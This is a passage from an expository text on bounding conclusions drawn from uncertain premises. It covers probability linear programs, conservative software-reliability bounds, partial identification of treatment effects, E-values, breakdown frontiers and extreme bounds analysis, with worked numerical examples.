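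A linear program can also use information that the sum theorem leaves out. Suppose the council knows there is at least a 5% chance that both of its premises are false, perhaps because a mild winter would affect both speeds and injuries. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 10% + 20% − 5% = 25%, so the floor on the conclusion's probability rises from 70% to 75%. The premises' probabilities can also be ranges, which turn equations into inequalities. If the program has no solution, the probabilities are inconsistent and need revising.

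The solver can also prove its answer by giving a weight for each condition. In Hooker's example, the weights that prove the floor are 1 for each premise. A reader can check them by confirming that at least one premise is false in each of the four combinations where *C* is false. Adams and Levine suggest that people who want to be surer of a conclusion should start with the premises that have the largest weights. They warn that new evidence about one premise can change the probabilities of the others.

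The drawback is that *n* basic sentences have 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, which is 1,024 for ten sentences and more than a billion for thirty. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that even deciding whether the given probabilities are consistent is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The problem is still NP-complete for some kinds of sentences whose consistency is easy to test without probabilities.

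Most solvers use *column generation*, which starts with a few combinations and adds another only if it would improve the bound. This can work because a best solution never needs more combinations than there are equations. Hooker's program has four equations, and the solution above uses four of the eight combinations. Another option is to solve a smaller, less exact program, such as one that merges the unknowns into fewer quantities. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (Boros and Lee, 2021) improves on some programs of this kind. The bounds from these smaller programs may be wider than necessary, but they are still correct.

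### Sets of probability distributions

In Hooker's example, many probability distributions over the eight combinations satisfy the equations. We can keep them all instead of choosing one. Such a set of distributions is called a *credal set*, and the statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of these sets in a 1991 book. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. An ordinary probability judgment is a credal set with one member, and complete ignorance is the set of all distributions. An interval-valued premise is the set of all distributions that assign probability 1 to the quantity lying in the interval. The same idea yields bounds on causal effects from incomplete data.

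Credal sets give bounds on averages as well as on probabilities, and the two can point in different directions. Suppose now that the official is certain about the cost of a hospital stay and of the programme, and her only doubt is the 5% chance that a dose's probability of preventing a stay is below 0.01875. She can be at least 95% sure that the programme will not lose money. But her beliefs also allow a 5% chance that the vaccine does nothing, with the probability exactly 0.01875 otherwise. If a stay costs $4,000 and the programme $750,000, the expected benefit is

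$$0.95\times 0.01875\times 10{,}000\times \$4{,}000 - \$750{,}000 = -\$37{,}500$$

An official who cares about the average result therefore needs to say more about the bad 5%.

### Conservative claims about reliability

Engineers who assess safety systems face the same problem. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK has a software-based system that shuts it down in an emergency. In the early 1990s the system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure. Some of the reasoning seems to have been that if people are reasonably confident of one in 10,000, one in 1,000 is cautious enough to treat as true.

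*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) worked out when this reasoning is justified. Let *q* be the system's unknown probability of failure on a demand. A full Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that gives the assessor's probability for every possible value of *q* before any testing. Assessors can rarely supply one. Suppose an assessor will say only that *q* is at most *y*, with confidence 1 − *x*. *Conservative Bayesian inference* considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the worst result.

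The worst prior is easy to find. The assessor has put a probability of 1 − *x* on values up to *y*, and the worst of those is *y* itself. The remaining *x* could all be on *q* = 1, a system that always fails. The expected probability of failure is therefore at most

$$(1-x)\cdot y + x\cdot 1 = x+y-xy$$

If *y* = 0.0001 and *x* = 0.0009, the bound is 0.00099991, just under one in 1,000. An assessor therefore has to be 99.91% confident of one in 10,000 to treat one in 1,000 as true on this basis. With 99% confidence, which many people would call high, the bound is 0.010099, about ten times too large. The formula is symmetric in *x* and *y*, and the bound can never be smaller than the assessor's doubt, however good the system is supposed to be.

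Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing, but it improves quickly once the system has worked without failing. After *n* demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each value of *q* by (1 − *q*)ⁿ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A system that always fails is ruled out after one success. The worst prior now puts the doubt *x* on some smaller value *z*. After *n* successes, the doubt has shrunk to

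$$w=\frac{x(1-z)^n}{x(1-z)^n+(1-x)(1-y)^n}$$

and the expected probability of failure is *y* + *w*(*z* − *y*). The worst *z* is the one that makes this as large as possible.

The worst *z* is neither very high nor very low, because the successes make a high *z* very unlikely and a low *z* adds little to the expected probability of failure. For *y* = 0.0005 and 99% confidence, the worst *z* is about one half after one success and about one in fifty after fifty successes. The table gives the resulting bounds on the expected probability of failure.

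| Demands without failure | 90% confident that *q* ≤ 0.0005 | 99% confident | 99% confident, including a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.010495 | 0.010245 |
| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.003011 | 0.002759 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.000852 | 0.000599 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000573 | 0.000318 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000504 | 0.000189 |

In the two middle columns the bound approaches 0.0005 but never drops below it, because the assessor has not ruled out that *q* is exactly 0.0005 and no number of successes can rule it out. In the last column the assessor also gives a 50% chance that the software has no faults, and the bound falls towards zero as successes accumulate.

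### Every prior, but only two numbers

The bound holds for every prior that fits the assessor's statement, which is reassuring, but the result therefore depends entirely on *x* and *y*. Lowering the confidence from 99.91% to 99% makes the bound ten times worse, and few people could explain what evidence would justify one figure and not the other. A well-calibrated assessor who claims 99.91% confidence is wrong about once in 1,100 systems. Distinguishing that assessor from one who is wrong once in 100 would take a record of hundreds of comparable systems whose true failure rates later became known.

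Bishop and colleagues, who favour the method, say that it is hard to get even one or two pairs of *x* and *y* from an expert, and that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions. They present this as common knowledge without measuring it. Data on how the software was developed may not help much. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that excluded methods for predicting reliability from such data because the results did not deserve confidence.

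Representative testing is a better source, but it is slow. If every value of *q* is assumed equally likely before testing, a standard calculation shows that 4,602 demands without failure justify 99% confidence that *q* is below one in 1,000. For 99.91% confidence that *q* is below one in 10,000, about 70,000 demands without failure are needed.

People are also unreliable at combining uncertain premises. In the experiments in *Reasoning from uncertain premises*, people most often rated the conclusion as likely as the weaker premise or less likely, and individuals were inconsistent from one problem to the next. In the council's case, the conclusion could be 80% likely, the same as the weaker premise, but the premises only guarantee that it is at least 70% likely. It therefore makes sense to ask people about each premise separately and combine their answers arithmetically.

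Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general problem, in which the assessor gives probabilities for any number of ranges of *q* and the system may have failed some tests. If there are only two ranges, as with a single *x* and *y*, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many tests the system passes. This is because the probability that the assessor gave to low values of *q* might all have been on *q* being exactly zero. The failure rules that out, and the remaining probability could all be on values of *q* close to 1. To avoid this, the assessor must also have grounds for thinking that the software is very good but not perfect.

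Salako and Muhammad also measure how much extra testing this caution requires. To be about 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor whose prior treats all values of *q* as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of *q*, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, the worst case requires 46,861. The difference comes entirely from the prior's detailed shape within those ranges, which the assessor may have had no reason to believe.

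The bound allows for different priors, but it still assumes that *q* stays constant and that failures on different demands are independent. Software failures may well be correlated, and Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results considerably. The worst prior also depends on the question, so an engineer can't get a safe figure for a hundred demands by taking the chance of success implied by the bound for one demand and raising it to the power of 100.

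Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging whether a simple, formally verified program has no faults at all than estimating a tiny probability of failure for a complex one. Experts also don't need to name an exact confidence. Upper limits on *x* and *y* are enough, because *x* + *y* − *xy* rises with both, and Salako and Muhammad suggest using ranges for the assessor's probabilities in future work. But the worst case then depends on the least favourable end of the range. An assessor who can say only that confidence in a failure probability of one in 10,000 is somewhere between 98% and 99.95% has to use 98%. Before any testing, the bound is then 0.020098, about twenty times the figure regulators accepted at Sizewell B.

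## Drawing empirical conclusions from fewer assumptions

Safety assessors have to supply their own probabilities, but in surveys, medicine and economics, data support some of an argument's premises, and people disagree about the rest. Suppose 80% of a large random sample answer a survey, and 60% of those who answer say yes, which is 48% of the sample. The true share is 48% if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 68% if they would all have said yes. A pollster who reports 60% assumes that the people who didn't answer are like those who did. Someone who doubts this can still conclude that the share is between 48% and 68%.

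### Partial identification

Economists call this approach *partial identification*. Its main developer, Manski, explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that researchers start with the assumptions they can defend and work out every value of the quantity they are studying that is compatible with those assumptions and the data. These values form the *identification region*. The quantity is partially identified if the region contains more than one value but excludes some that were possible beforehand.

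A bigger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't shrink the region. If 20% of people don't answer, the region is 20 percentage points wide whether the pollster contacts a thousand people or a million. In simulations of vaccine studies, *Causal Vaccine Effects on Post-infection Outcomes in the Naturally Infected* (2026) found that the typical width of the bounds did not depend on the sample size.

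Adding assumptions shrinks the region, but the stronger the assumptions, the less believable the conclusions that rest on them. Manski calls this the *law of decreasing credibility*. It is close to the rule that a weaker premise is at least as probable as a stronger one. Like that rule, it applies to two sets of assumptions only when one implies the other. It also doesn't measure how credible any assumption is. Manski doubts that credibility has a deep definition, and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

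### Forty per cent treated

Suppose 40% of a group of patients received a treatment, and 70% of the treated patients recovered, compared with 50% of the untreated patients. The *average treatment effect* is the share who would recover if everyone received the treatment, minus the share who would recover if nobody did. Subtracting the two recovery rates gives an estimate of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, but this assumes that the two groups would have recovered at the same rate if both had been treated or if neither had. That assumption might be false, for example because the treated patients were healthier to begin with.

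Without that assumption, the data still say something. Treated patients who recovered make up 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 of the group. Nobody knows how many of the untreated 60% would have recovered with treatment, so the answer could be none or all of them. Write *Y*₁ for the share who would recover if everyone received the treatment and *Y*₀ for the share if nobody did. Then

$$Y_1 \in [0.28,\; 0.28+0.6] = [0.28,\,0.88]$$

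$$Y_0 \in [0.30,\; 0.30+0.4] = [0.30,\,0.70]$$

$$Y_1 - Y_0 \in [0.28-0.70,\; 0.88-0.30] = [-0.42,\,0.58]$$

Without data, a treatment's average effect on an outcome that either happens or doesn't could be anywhere from −1 to 1. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) shows that data always halve the width of this range. Each patient's outcome is missing under exactly one of the two treatment options, so the missing shares add up to 1, which is the width of the new range. That range always includes zero, so the data alone can never show whether the treatment helps. It still relies on premises, such as that the records are correct and that treating one patient doesn't affect another.

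**Treatment never harms.** Suppose that anyone who would recover without the treatment would also recover with it. The average effect then can't be negative, so the range becomes [0, 0.58]. The upper end doesn't change, because the most favourable case already fits the assumption. The new lower end comes from the assumption alone, so using it to argue that the treatment is harmless would be circular. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds, which would make this dependence obvious.

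**Monotone selection.** Suppose the treated patients would have done at least as well as the untreated ones under either option, perhaps because doctors chose the fitter patients. Then the untreated would have recovered at a rate of at most 0.7 with treatment, and the treated at a rate of at least 0.5 without it. So *Y*₁ is at most 0.7, *Y*₀ is at least 0.5, and the effect is at most 0.2. If doctors instead chose the sickest patients, both inequalities reverse and the effect is *at least* 0.2. The reader therefore has to know how doctors chose patients to tell whether 0.2 is an upper or a lower bound.

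**An instrument.** An *instrumental variable* is something that affects who gets treated but is unrelated to how well people would do under either option. Suppose half the patients went to clinic A, which treated 70% of them, and half to clinic B, which treated 10%. The recovery rates were the same at both clinics, 0.7 with treatment and 0.5 without. Computing the ranges for each clinic gives:

| | Range for *Y*₁ | Range for *Y*₀ |
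|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0.49 to 0.79 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| Clinic B | 0.07 to 0.97 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

If the two clinics have similar patients, *Y*₁ must be the same at both, so it must lie within both clinics' ranges for *Y*₁. The same holds for *Y*₀. Clinic A therefore determines the range for *Y*₁ and clinic B the range for *Y*₀, and the effect is between 0.49 − 0.55 = −0.06 and 0.79 − 0.45 = 0.34. This conclusion assumes that neither clinic attracts sicker patients or gives better care in other ways. If the two clinics' ranges had not overlapped, the data would have refuted that assumption.

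Assuming both that treatment never harms and that the two clinics' patients are alike supports a stronger conclusion than either assumption alone. At clinic A, 64% of patients recovered, compared with 52% at clinic B. If treatment never harms, treating everyone at clinic A would give a recovery rate of at least 64%, and treating no one at clinic B would give a rate of at most 52%. Since the patients are alike, treating everyone rather than no one would raise the recovery rate by at least 12 percentage points.

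| Assumptions | Average effect |
|---|---|
| None of those below | −0.42 to 0.58 |
| Treatment never harms | 0 to 0.58 |
| Fitter patients got the treatment | −0.42 to 0.20 |
| The clinics' patients are alike | −0.06 to 0.34 |
| Alike, and treatment never harms | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| All three | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Treated and untreated patients are alike | 0.20 |

When people doubt that an instrument is completely unrelated to the outcome, they can assume an inequality instead of an equality. *Testing the Solvability of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025) gives the example of test scores and wages. It is hard to believe that people with high and low scores would earn the same with the same schooling, but easier to believe that high scorers would earn at least as much. Economists call the score a *monotone* instrumental variable.

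### Changing the question

Many economists use an instrument to get a single number instead of a range. Suppose clinic A would treat everyone whom clinic B would treat. Then 60% of patients are *compliers*, who would get the treatment at A but not at B. The whole difference in recovery between the clinics must come from them, so the average effect among them is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. This is the *local average treatment effect*. It doesn't cover the 10% of patients whom both clinics would treat or the 30% whom neither would. The range from −0.06 to 0.34 is wide only because of these two groups.

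Manski objects that policymakers rarely need to know the effect on compliers. He compares economists who estimate it to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Imbens, in *Instrumental Variables* (2014), calls Manski's approach principled and coherent but thinks reporting only bounds discards information. Two datasets can give the same bounds when one has clear evidence that the treatment helps compliers and the other has no evidence that it helps anyone. He recommends reporting the bounds and the effect on compliers, which seems right because neither replaces the other.

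Researchers can also narrow the range by assuming bounds on the average effect among people who are not compliers, as *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) proposes. If a doctor assumes that the average effect on those patients is between 0 and 0.4, the overall effect is between 0.12 and 0.28.

### Food in childhood and adulthood

Gundersen, Kreider and Pepper (2025), in *The Lifecycle Transmission of Food Security*, used these methods to ask whether growing up with enough food makes people more likely to have enough as adults. Their data come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed a sample of American families since 1968. The main sample is 2,249 people who were under 15 in 1999, lived in households with incomes of at most twice the poverty line, and were between 17 and 30 in 2015. In both years the survey asked 18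 questions, such as whether adults had skipped meals because there wasn't enough money for food. A household counts as *food secure* if it answered yes to at most two of them.

In 1999, 68.1% of the sample lived in food-secure households. By 2015, 78.9% of this group were food secure, compared with 62.7% of the rest. The difference of about 16 percentage points would be the causal effect if childhood food security were unrelated to everything else that affects adult food security. Gundersen and colleagues call that assumption untenable because a parent's addiction or lack of schooling, for example, could affect food security in both childhood and adulthood. They also avoid the usual regression assumptions that the effect is the same for similar people and that the relationships are linear.

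In their place they add three weaker assumptions, one at a time:

- *Monotone selection.* Those who were food secure as children would have done at least as well as the others, on average, under either condition.
- *Income as a monotone instrument.* Under either condition, children from higher-income households would do at least as well on average as children from poorer ones.
- *No harm on average.* Being food secure as a child doesn't reduce the chance of being food secure as an adult.

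| Assumptions | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None of the three | −34.4 to 65.6 |
| Monotone selection | −34.4 to 16.1 |
| Also income as a monotone instrument | −29.7 to 10.5 |
| Also no harm on average | 5.7 to 10.5 |

Under all three assumptions, growing up food secure raises the chance of being food secure as an adult by 5.7 to 10.5 points. The range is 5.9 to 6.7 points for nonwhite people and 0.1 to 13.6 points for white people, though the 0.1 is not significantly different from zero. These results still depend on people having answered the questions accurately and having left the survey only for unrelated reasons.

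Assuming no harm would by itself only raise the lower end to zero. The rest of the 5.7 points comes from combining assumptions, as with the two clinics. If food security does no harm, the share of an income group that was food secure in 2015 is a floor on how the group would have done if all of them had been food secure as children, and a ceiling on how it would have done if none had been. By the income assumption, a poorer group's floor also applies to every richer group. The floor can therefore exceed the ceiling only if some poorer group did better than some richer one. The 5.7 points depend on places in the data where the usual relationship between income and food security is reversed, which can happen by chance in a small sample. Gundersen and colleagues correct for the bias this creates, and report that the effect is still positive after allowing for sampling error. A reader might still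 want to see which income groups produced the result.

Gundersen and colleagues also ran a standard regression, using as an instrument whether a state fingerprinted applicants for food assistance. The estimated effect was −43.7 points. Without any of the three assumptions, the lowest possible effect is −34.4 points, so no values of the missing outcomes could make the regression's estimate correct. They conclude that the regression's assumptions are invalid.

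### How false can an assumption be?

*Breakdown analysis* starts from a conclusion and measures how false an assumption would have to be before the conclusion no longer follows. As in quantifier elimination, the goal is to find the weakest sufficient premise, but here the premises include data.

The simple comparison in the medical example assumes that the untreated patients would have recovered at a rate of 0.7 with treatment and that the treated patients would have recovered at a rate of 0.5 without it. Suppose that each rate could be wrong by up to *δ*. In the worst case,

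$$Y_1 = 0.28 + 0.6\,(0.7-\delta) = 0.7 - 0.6\,\delta$$

$$Y_0 = 0.30 + 0.4\,(0.5+\delta) = 0.5 + 0.4\,\delta$$

so the effect is at least 0.2 − *δ*. The breakdown point is *δ* = 0.2. The treatment helps on average unless hidden differences between the groups amount to at least 20 percentage points.

When *δ* is zero, the range is a single number, and as *δ* grows, the range widens to the worst case of −0.42 to 0.58. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) describes many methods that move between these extremes. Researchers often defend a doubtful assumption as an approximation without saying how close they think it is. According to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), Manski and John Pepper dealt with this by replacing equalities with limits like *δ*. If researchers set several such limits too close to zero, there may be no value that satisfies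 them all.

### Smoking and the E-value

The most famous breakdown argument is about whether smoking causes lung cancer. In the 1950s, studies found that cigarette smokers got the disease about nine times as often as nonsmokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, in which case smoking itself could be harmless. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out what properties such a gene would need in order to explain the difference in cancer rates.

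Suppose smoking has no effect. Let *r*₁ be the risk of cancer for people with the gene and *r*₀ the lower risk for people without it, and let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the shares of smokers and nonsmokers who have it. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the nonsmokers' is

$$\frac{r_0 + p_1(r_1-r_0)}{r_0 + p_0(r_1-r_0)} \;\le\; \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

because adding the same amount, *r*₀, to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1. To produce a ratio of nine, the gene has to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 12% of nonsmokers had it, even a gene that every smoker had would not be common enough. Similar algebra shows that the gene must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine. Nobody knew of anything like that, whereas the claim that smokers and nonsmokers are alike in every other way would have been impossible to defend.

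Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele extended this argument by asking how strong both links must be at once. Suppose a hidden factor is *a* times as common among people exposed to something as among the rest, and multiplies the risk of disease by *b*. It does most damage when every exposed person has it. Measured against the risk of someone without the factor, their risk is then *b*, while the average risk of the unexposed is 1 + (*b* − 1)/*a*. The factor alone can therefore produce a risk ratio of at most

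$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

The *E-value* is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal. Setting both to *E* and the expression to the observed risk ratio *RR* gives *E*² = *RR*(2*E* − 1), and so

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden factor whose links to the exposure and the outcome are both weaker than 3.41 can't explain the whole association. For smoking, with a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is about 17.5.

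*Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) points out that the E-value refers to links that remain after the study has adjusted for the factors it measured. An E-value of 2 may therefore be reassuring in a study that has adjusted for age, income and health, but not in one that has adjusted for nothing.

*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) criticizes some E-value analyses for assuming that the hidden factor is linked equally strongly to the exposure and the outcome, and that every exposed person has it. The second criticism matters less when the aim is a bound, because assuming that every exposed person has the factor is the worst case and can't make a result look more secure than it is. The first is more serious, because a real factor might have one strong link and one weak one.

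### Matched pairs and parallel trends

Paul Rosenbaum's *Γ* (gamma) instead measures how far treatment is from random. Two people who look identical in the data might still differ in a hidden way that makes one more likely to get treated. Rosenbaum assumes that their odds of treatment differ by at most a factor of *Γ*, so *Γ* = 1 means treatment is as good as random. He places no limit on how strongly the hidden difference affects the outcome.

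Suppose that in ten matched pairs, one person received a treatment and the other didn't, and in every pair only the treated person recovered. If the treatment does nothing, the person in each pair who recovered would have done so anyway, and happened to be the one who got the treatment. With random treatment the chance of that is one half for each pair, or 1 in 1,024 for all ten. With hidden differences it is at most

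$$\left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{10}$$

The largest possible p-value is 0.017 for *Γ* = 2 and 0.056 for *Γ* = 3. It passes 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when *Γ* is about 2.9. So the evidence against "the treatment does nothing" remains significant unless a hidden difference could nearly triple one person's odds of treatment relative to the other's.

Studies of new laws often use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a state that adopted a law with the change in states that didn't. This assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the law, the state would have changed by as much as the others. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth use the years before the law to judge how wrong this assumption might be. One of their methods assumes that after the law passed, the trends would have diverged even without it, but in any one year by at most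 *M* times the largest one-year divergence seen before the law.

Suppose a state's injury rate falls by 10 per 100,000 more than its neighbours' in the year after it adopts a law. Before the law, the gap between them never changed by more than 4 in a year. If *M* = 1, the law reduced the rate by between 6 and 14 in its first year. The conclusion that the law reduced injuries holds only if *M* is below 2.5. By the second year the trends have had twice as long to diverge, so they could account for a change of 8 even with *M* = 1. These figures leave out sampling error, which Rambachan and Roth's method also accounts for.

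*State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) proposes similar bounds for a policy's effect in a single state, and argues that sampling error may not be meaningful there because the states are not a random sample. The credibility of the bounds then depends entirely on the assumed limit on how far trends diverge.

### Breakdown frontiers

A single breakdown point treats all the ways in which an assumption can fail as equally large. In the medical example, let *δ*₁ be the error for the untreated patients and *δ*₀ the error for the treated ones. The effect is positive whenever

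$$0.6\,\delta_1 + 0.4\,\delta_0 < 0.2$$

If *δ*₀ is zero, the conclusion holds for any *δ*₁ below 0.33, and if *δ*₁ is zero, it holds for any *δ*₀ below 0.5. On a graph of *δ*₀ against *δ*₁, the line joining these two limits separates the combinations that support the conclusion from those that don't.

In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Masten and Poirier (2017) call such a boundary a *breakdown frontier* and show how to estimate it, with a margin for sampling error. Their example is the later wages of child soldiers in northern Uganda. Military service may teach some people useful skills and leave others traumatized or without schooling, so Masten and Poirier ask what share of people benefit as well as what the average effect is.

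Even a perfect experiment can't answer this without a further assumption, because nobody observes the same person's wage both with and without military service. The usual assumption is *rank invariance*, which means, for example, that someone who would earn more than 30% of people without serving would also earn more than 30% of people after serving. Masten and Poirier weaken this assumption by letting it fail for a share *t* of the population. They weaken the assumption of random recruitment by letting each person's probability of recruitment differ by up to *c* from the probability implied by their measured characteristics. The frontier then shows how much of one assumption must hold if the other partly fails.

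They found that weak enough conclusions hold despite failures of both assumptions together. Some stronger conclusions hold despite failures of rank invariance, but not necessarily despite failures of random recruitment. The average effect on wages doesn't depend on who would gain and who would lose, so objections to rank invariance don't undermine claims about it.

### When the range is too wide

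The most common complaint about bounds is that they don't settle anything. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers, but by 1977 Cochran thought the results too large to be useful. *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) reanalysed data on 899 people from a study of a job-search programme to find out how much of the programme's effect came through an intermediate step. The bounds were generally quite wide but narrowed with more assumptions. Six assumptions were enough to show that the effect through that step was not negative, and a seventh made the bounds for certain subgroups very tight.

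In *Bounds Estimation*, Christopher Adams uses the example of laws that make it easier to carry a gun in public. States with these laws had 81 fewer aggravated assaults per 100,000 people. If an assault rate could be anything from 0 to 100,000, the laws' effect could be anything from a fall of about 76,000 to a rise of about 24,000. Adams then assumes that no state's rate could lie outside the observed range, which narrows the effect to between a fall of 625 and a rise of 334. Even with that assumption, the laws could greatly reduce assaults or greatly increase them.

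He also assumes that states with these laws would have had lower assault rates even without them, and reports a range from −76 to 184. This range must be wrong because it excludes −81. If states had adopted the laws at random, the assumption would be true (as an equality) and the effect would be −81. Redoing the algebra gives −81 to 334. The error was in the algebra rather than the premises, and a proof assistant would have rejected the step.

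Manski replies to this complaint that if defensible assumptions leave a wide range, the data can't support a stronger conclusion, and researchers should say so. A precise estimate based on a false assumption is worse than a wide range. In the vaccine simulations, the single-number estimates became unreliable when both assumptions behind them failed, while the bounds included the true effect every time in large samples. A wide range can also be enough to reject a claim, as in the fingerprinting regression.

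Width is also a poor measure of usefulness, because even a wide range can settle a decision if it doesn't cross the point where the decision changes. If treatment never harms and costs nothing, the range from 0 to 0.58 is enough to justify treating everyone. With the range from −0.42 to 0.58, the data don't settle the choice, which then depends on values. Treating everyone could turn out worse than treating nobody by up to 0.42, while treating nobody could turn out worse by up to 0.58. Manski favours minimizing this possible loss, called *regret*, which means treating everyone. But treating everyone guarantees a recovery rate of only 28%, compared with 30% for treating nobody, so someone who wants the best guaranteed result would choose no treatment.

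### What counts as a large violation?

Breakdown measures avoid wide ranges by reporting how much error a conclusion can tolerate, but then people have to decide whether that is a lot. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) estimates that mortality in a county is 8.9% higher when exposure to an air pollutant is 9 rather than 5 micrograms per cubic metre. The E-value is 1.40, so a hidden factor could explain the result if it were linked to pollution and mortality, each by a ratio of 1.4. VanderWeele and Ding's guidance, as quoted in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023), is that a large E-value means it would take considerable confounding to explain the result away and a small one means it would take little, but this leaves open whether 1.4 is small.

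Whether a breakdown point is large enough to make a conclusion robust depends on the subject, so there is no universal threshold. Researchers can, however, compare the breakdown point with something they have measured. Suppose a hidden factor would need links of 1.4 to overturn the conclusion. If income, the strongest factor in the data, has links of only 1.2, the hidden factor would have to be stronger than income. Rambachan and Roth make such a comparison by measuring *M* in units of past divergence. But these comparisons assume that hidden factors resemble measured ones, or that the future resembles the past. If a state adopts a law in the same year that its largest employer closes, researchers can infer little from the trends before the law about how far they might diverge afterwards.

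A single number can also hide plausible ways for a conclusion to fail. With a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.41, but a factor that is only 2.5 times as common among the exposed can explain the whole association if it multiplies the risk by six. A reader who knows that no plausible factor is three times as common among the exposed might wrongly conclude that the result is robust. Reporting every pair of *a* and *b* that would explain the result prevents this mistake, as a breakdown frontier does for two assumptions. With four or five assumptions, though, the frontier has too many dimensions to draw.

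An E-value also does not cover other kinds of error. The food-security study could be wrong because families misreported skipped meals or because the poorest left the survey, and setting a limit on hidden common causes would not reveal either problem. Each breakdown measure tests only the assumption it was designed to relax, so a large value can distract from a weaker premise elsewhere in the argument.

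## Varying the regression specification

Breakdown measures usually take a regression's *specification* for granted, meaning its variables and the form of the equation that connects them. A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding others, called *controls*, fixed. Researchers often have dozens of possible controls and little theory to help them choose. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and published the ones they liked. He wanted them to report how much a conclusion changes across a whole set of specifications. This replaces the premise that one particular specification has the right controls with the weaker premise that some specification in the set does.

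### Extreme bounds

In *extreme bounds analysis*, the researcher sorts the variables into three groups. The *focus* variable is the one whose effect is in question, *free* variables appear in every regression, and *doubtful* variables may have no effect. The simplest procedure is to run a regression with each possible subset of the doubtful variables (four regressions if there are two doubtful variables) and note the highest and lowest estimates of the focus variable's effect.

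The answer depends on how the researcher records the data. A household's income is the sum of its spending and savings, so recording income and savings gives the same information as recording spending and savings. But dropping savings leaves income in the first case and spending in the second. Ericsson explains in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis* that Leamer and Herman Leonard avoided this problem by allowing every linear combination of the doubtful variables as well as every subset.

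Suppose an analyst compares many towns that lowered their speed limits (the numbers are invented). Let *x* be the cut in the limit, *z*₁ the town's spending on road repairs, *z*₂ the mildness of its winter and *y* the number of injuries prevented. With both controls, the estimated regression is

$$y = 0.5x + 3z_1 + 4z_2$$

Towns that cut their limits more also repaired their roads more, so *z*₁ rises by one unit, on average, for each unit of *x*. A regression that omits repairs attributes their effect to *x*, which raises the estimated effect of *x* from 0.5 to 3.5. The weather is unrelated to *x*, so including or omitting it doesn't change the estimate. All four regressions therefore give a positive effect, either 0.5 or 3.5.

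Now suppose the analyst combines the controls into a single index, such as 2*z*₁ + *z*₂. This forces the coefficients on repairs and weather, *g*₁ and *g*₂, into a fixed ratio. The estimated effect of *x* is always 3.5 − *g*₁, so its range depends on how high or low *g*₁ can go.

Without any restriction, the pair (*g*₁, *g*₂) is (3, 4). A fixed ratio confines it to a line through (0, 0). To keep the geometry simple, assume that the variation in repairs and weather that *x* doesn't explain is equally large for both and uncorrelated. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, then picks the point on the line closest to (3, 4). The segment from (3, 4) to that point meets the line at a right angle, so by Thales's theorem all such points lie on the circle that has (0, 0) and (3, 4) at opposite ends of a diameter. Its centre is (1.5, 2) and its radius is 2.5, so *g*₁ can be anything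 from −1 to 4, and the effect of *x* lies in

$$[\,3.5-4,\;\;3.5+1\,] = [-0.5,\;4.5]$$

The lower bound comes from the index 2*z*₁ + *z*₂, which puts too much weight on repairs. An effect that was positive in all four regressions can now be negative. With more than two doubtful variables, the circle becomes an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere.

### Executions and murders

Leamer used the method to study whether executions deter murder. The data, from a study by his student Walter McManus, covered 44 American states in 1950, of which 35 carried out executions. A regression with all the variables implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of 7.

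People who disagree about why murders happen would choose different controls, so Leamer imagined five groups, gave them tongue-in-cheek names, and computed the bounds for each. The punishment variables include the chances of conviction and execution and the time murderers serve. The economic variables include income and unemployment, and the social ones include the shares of young people and city dwellers. A negative number means an execution prevents murders.

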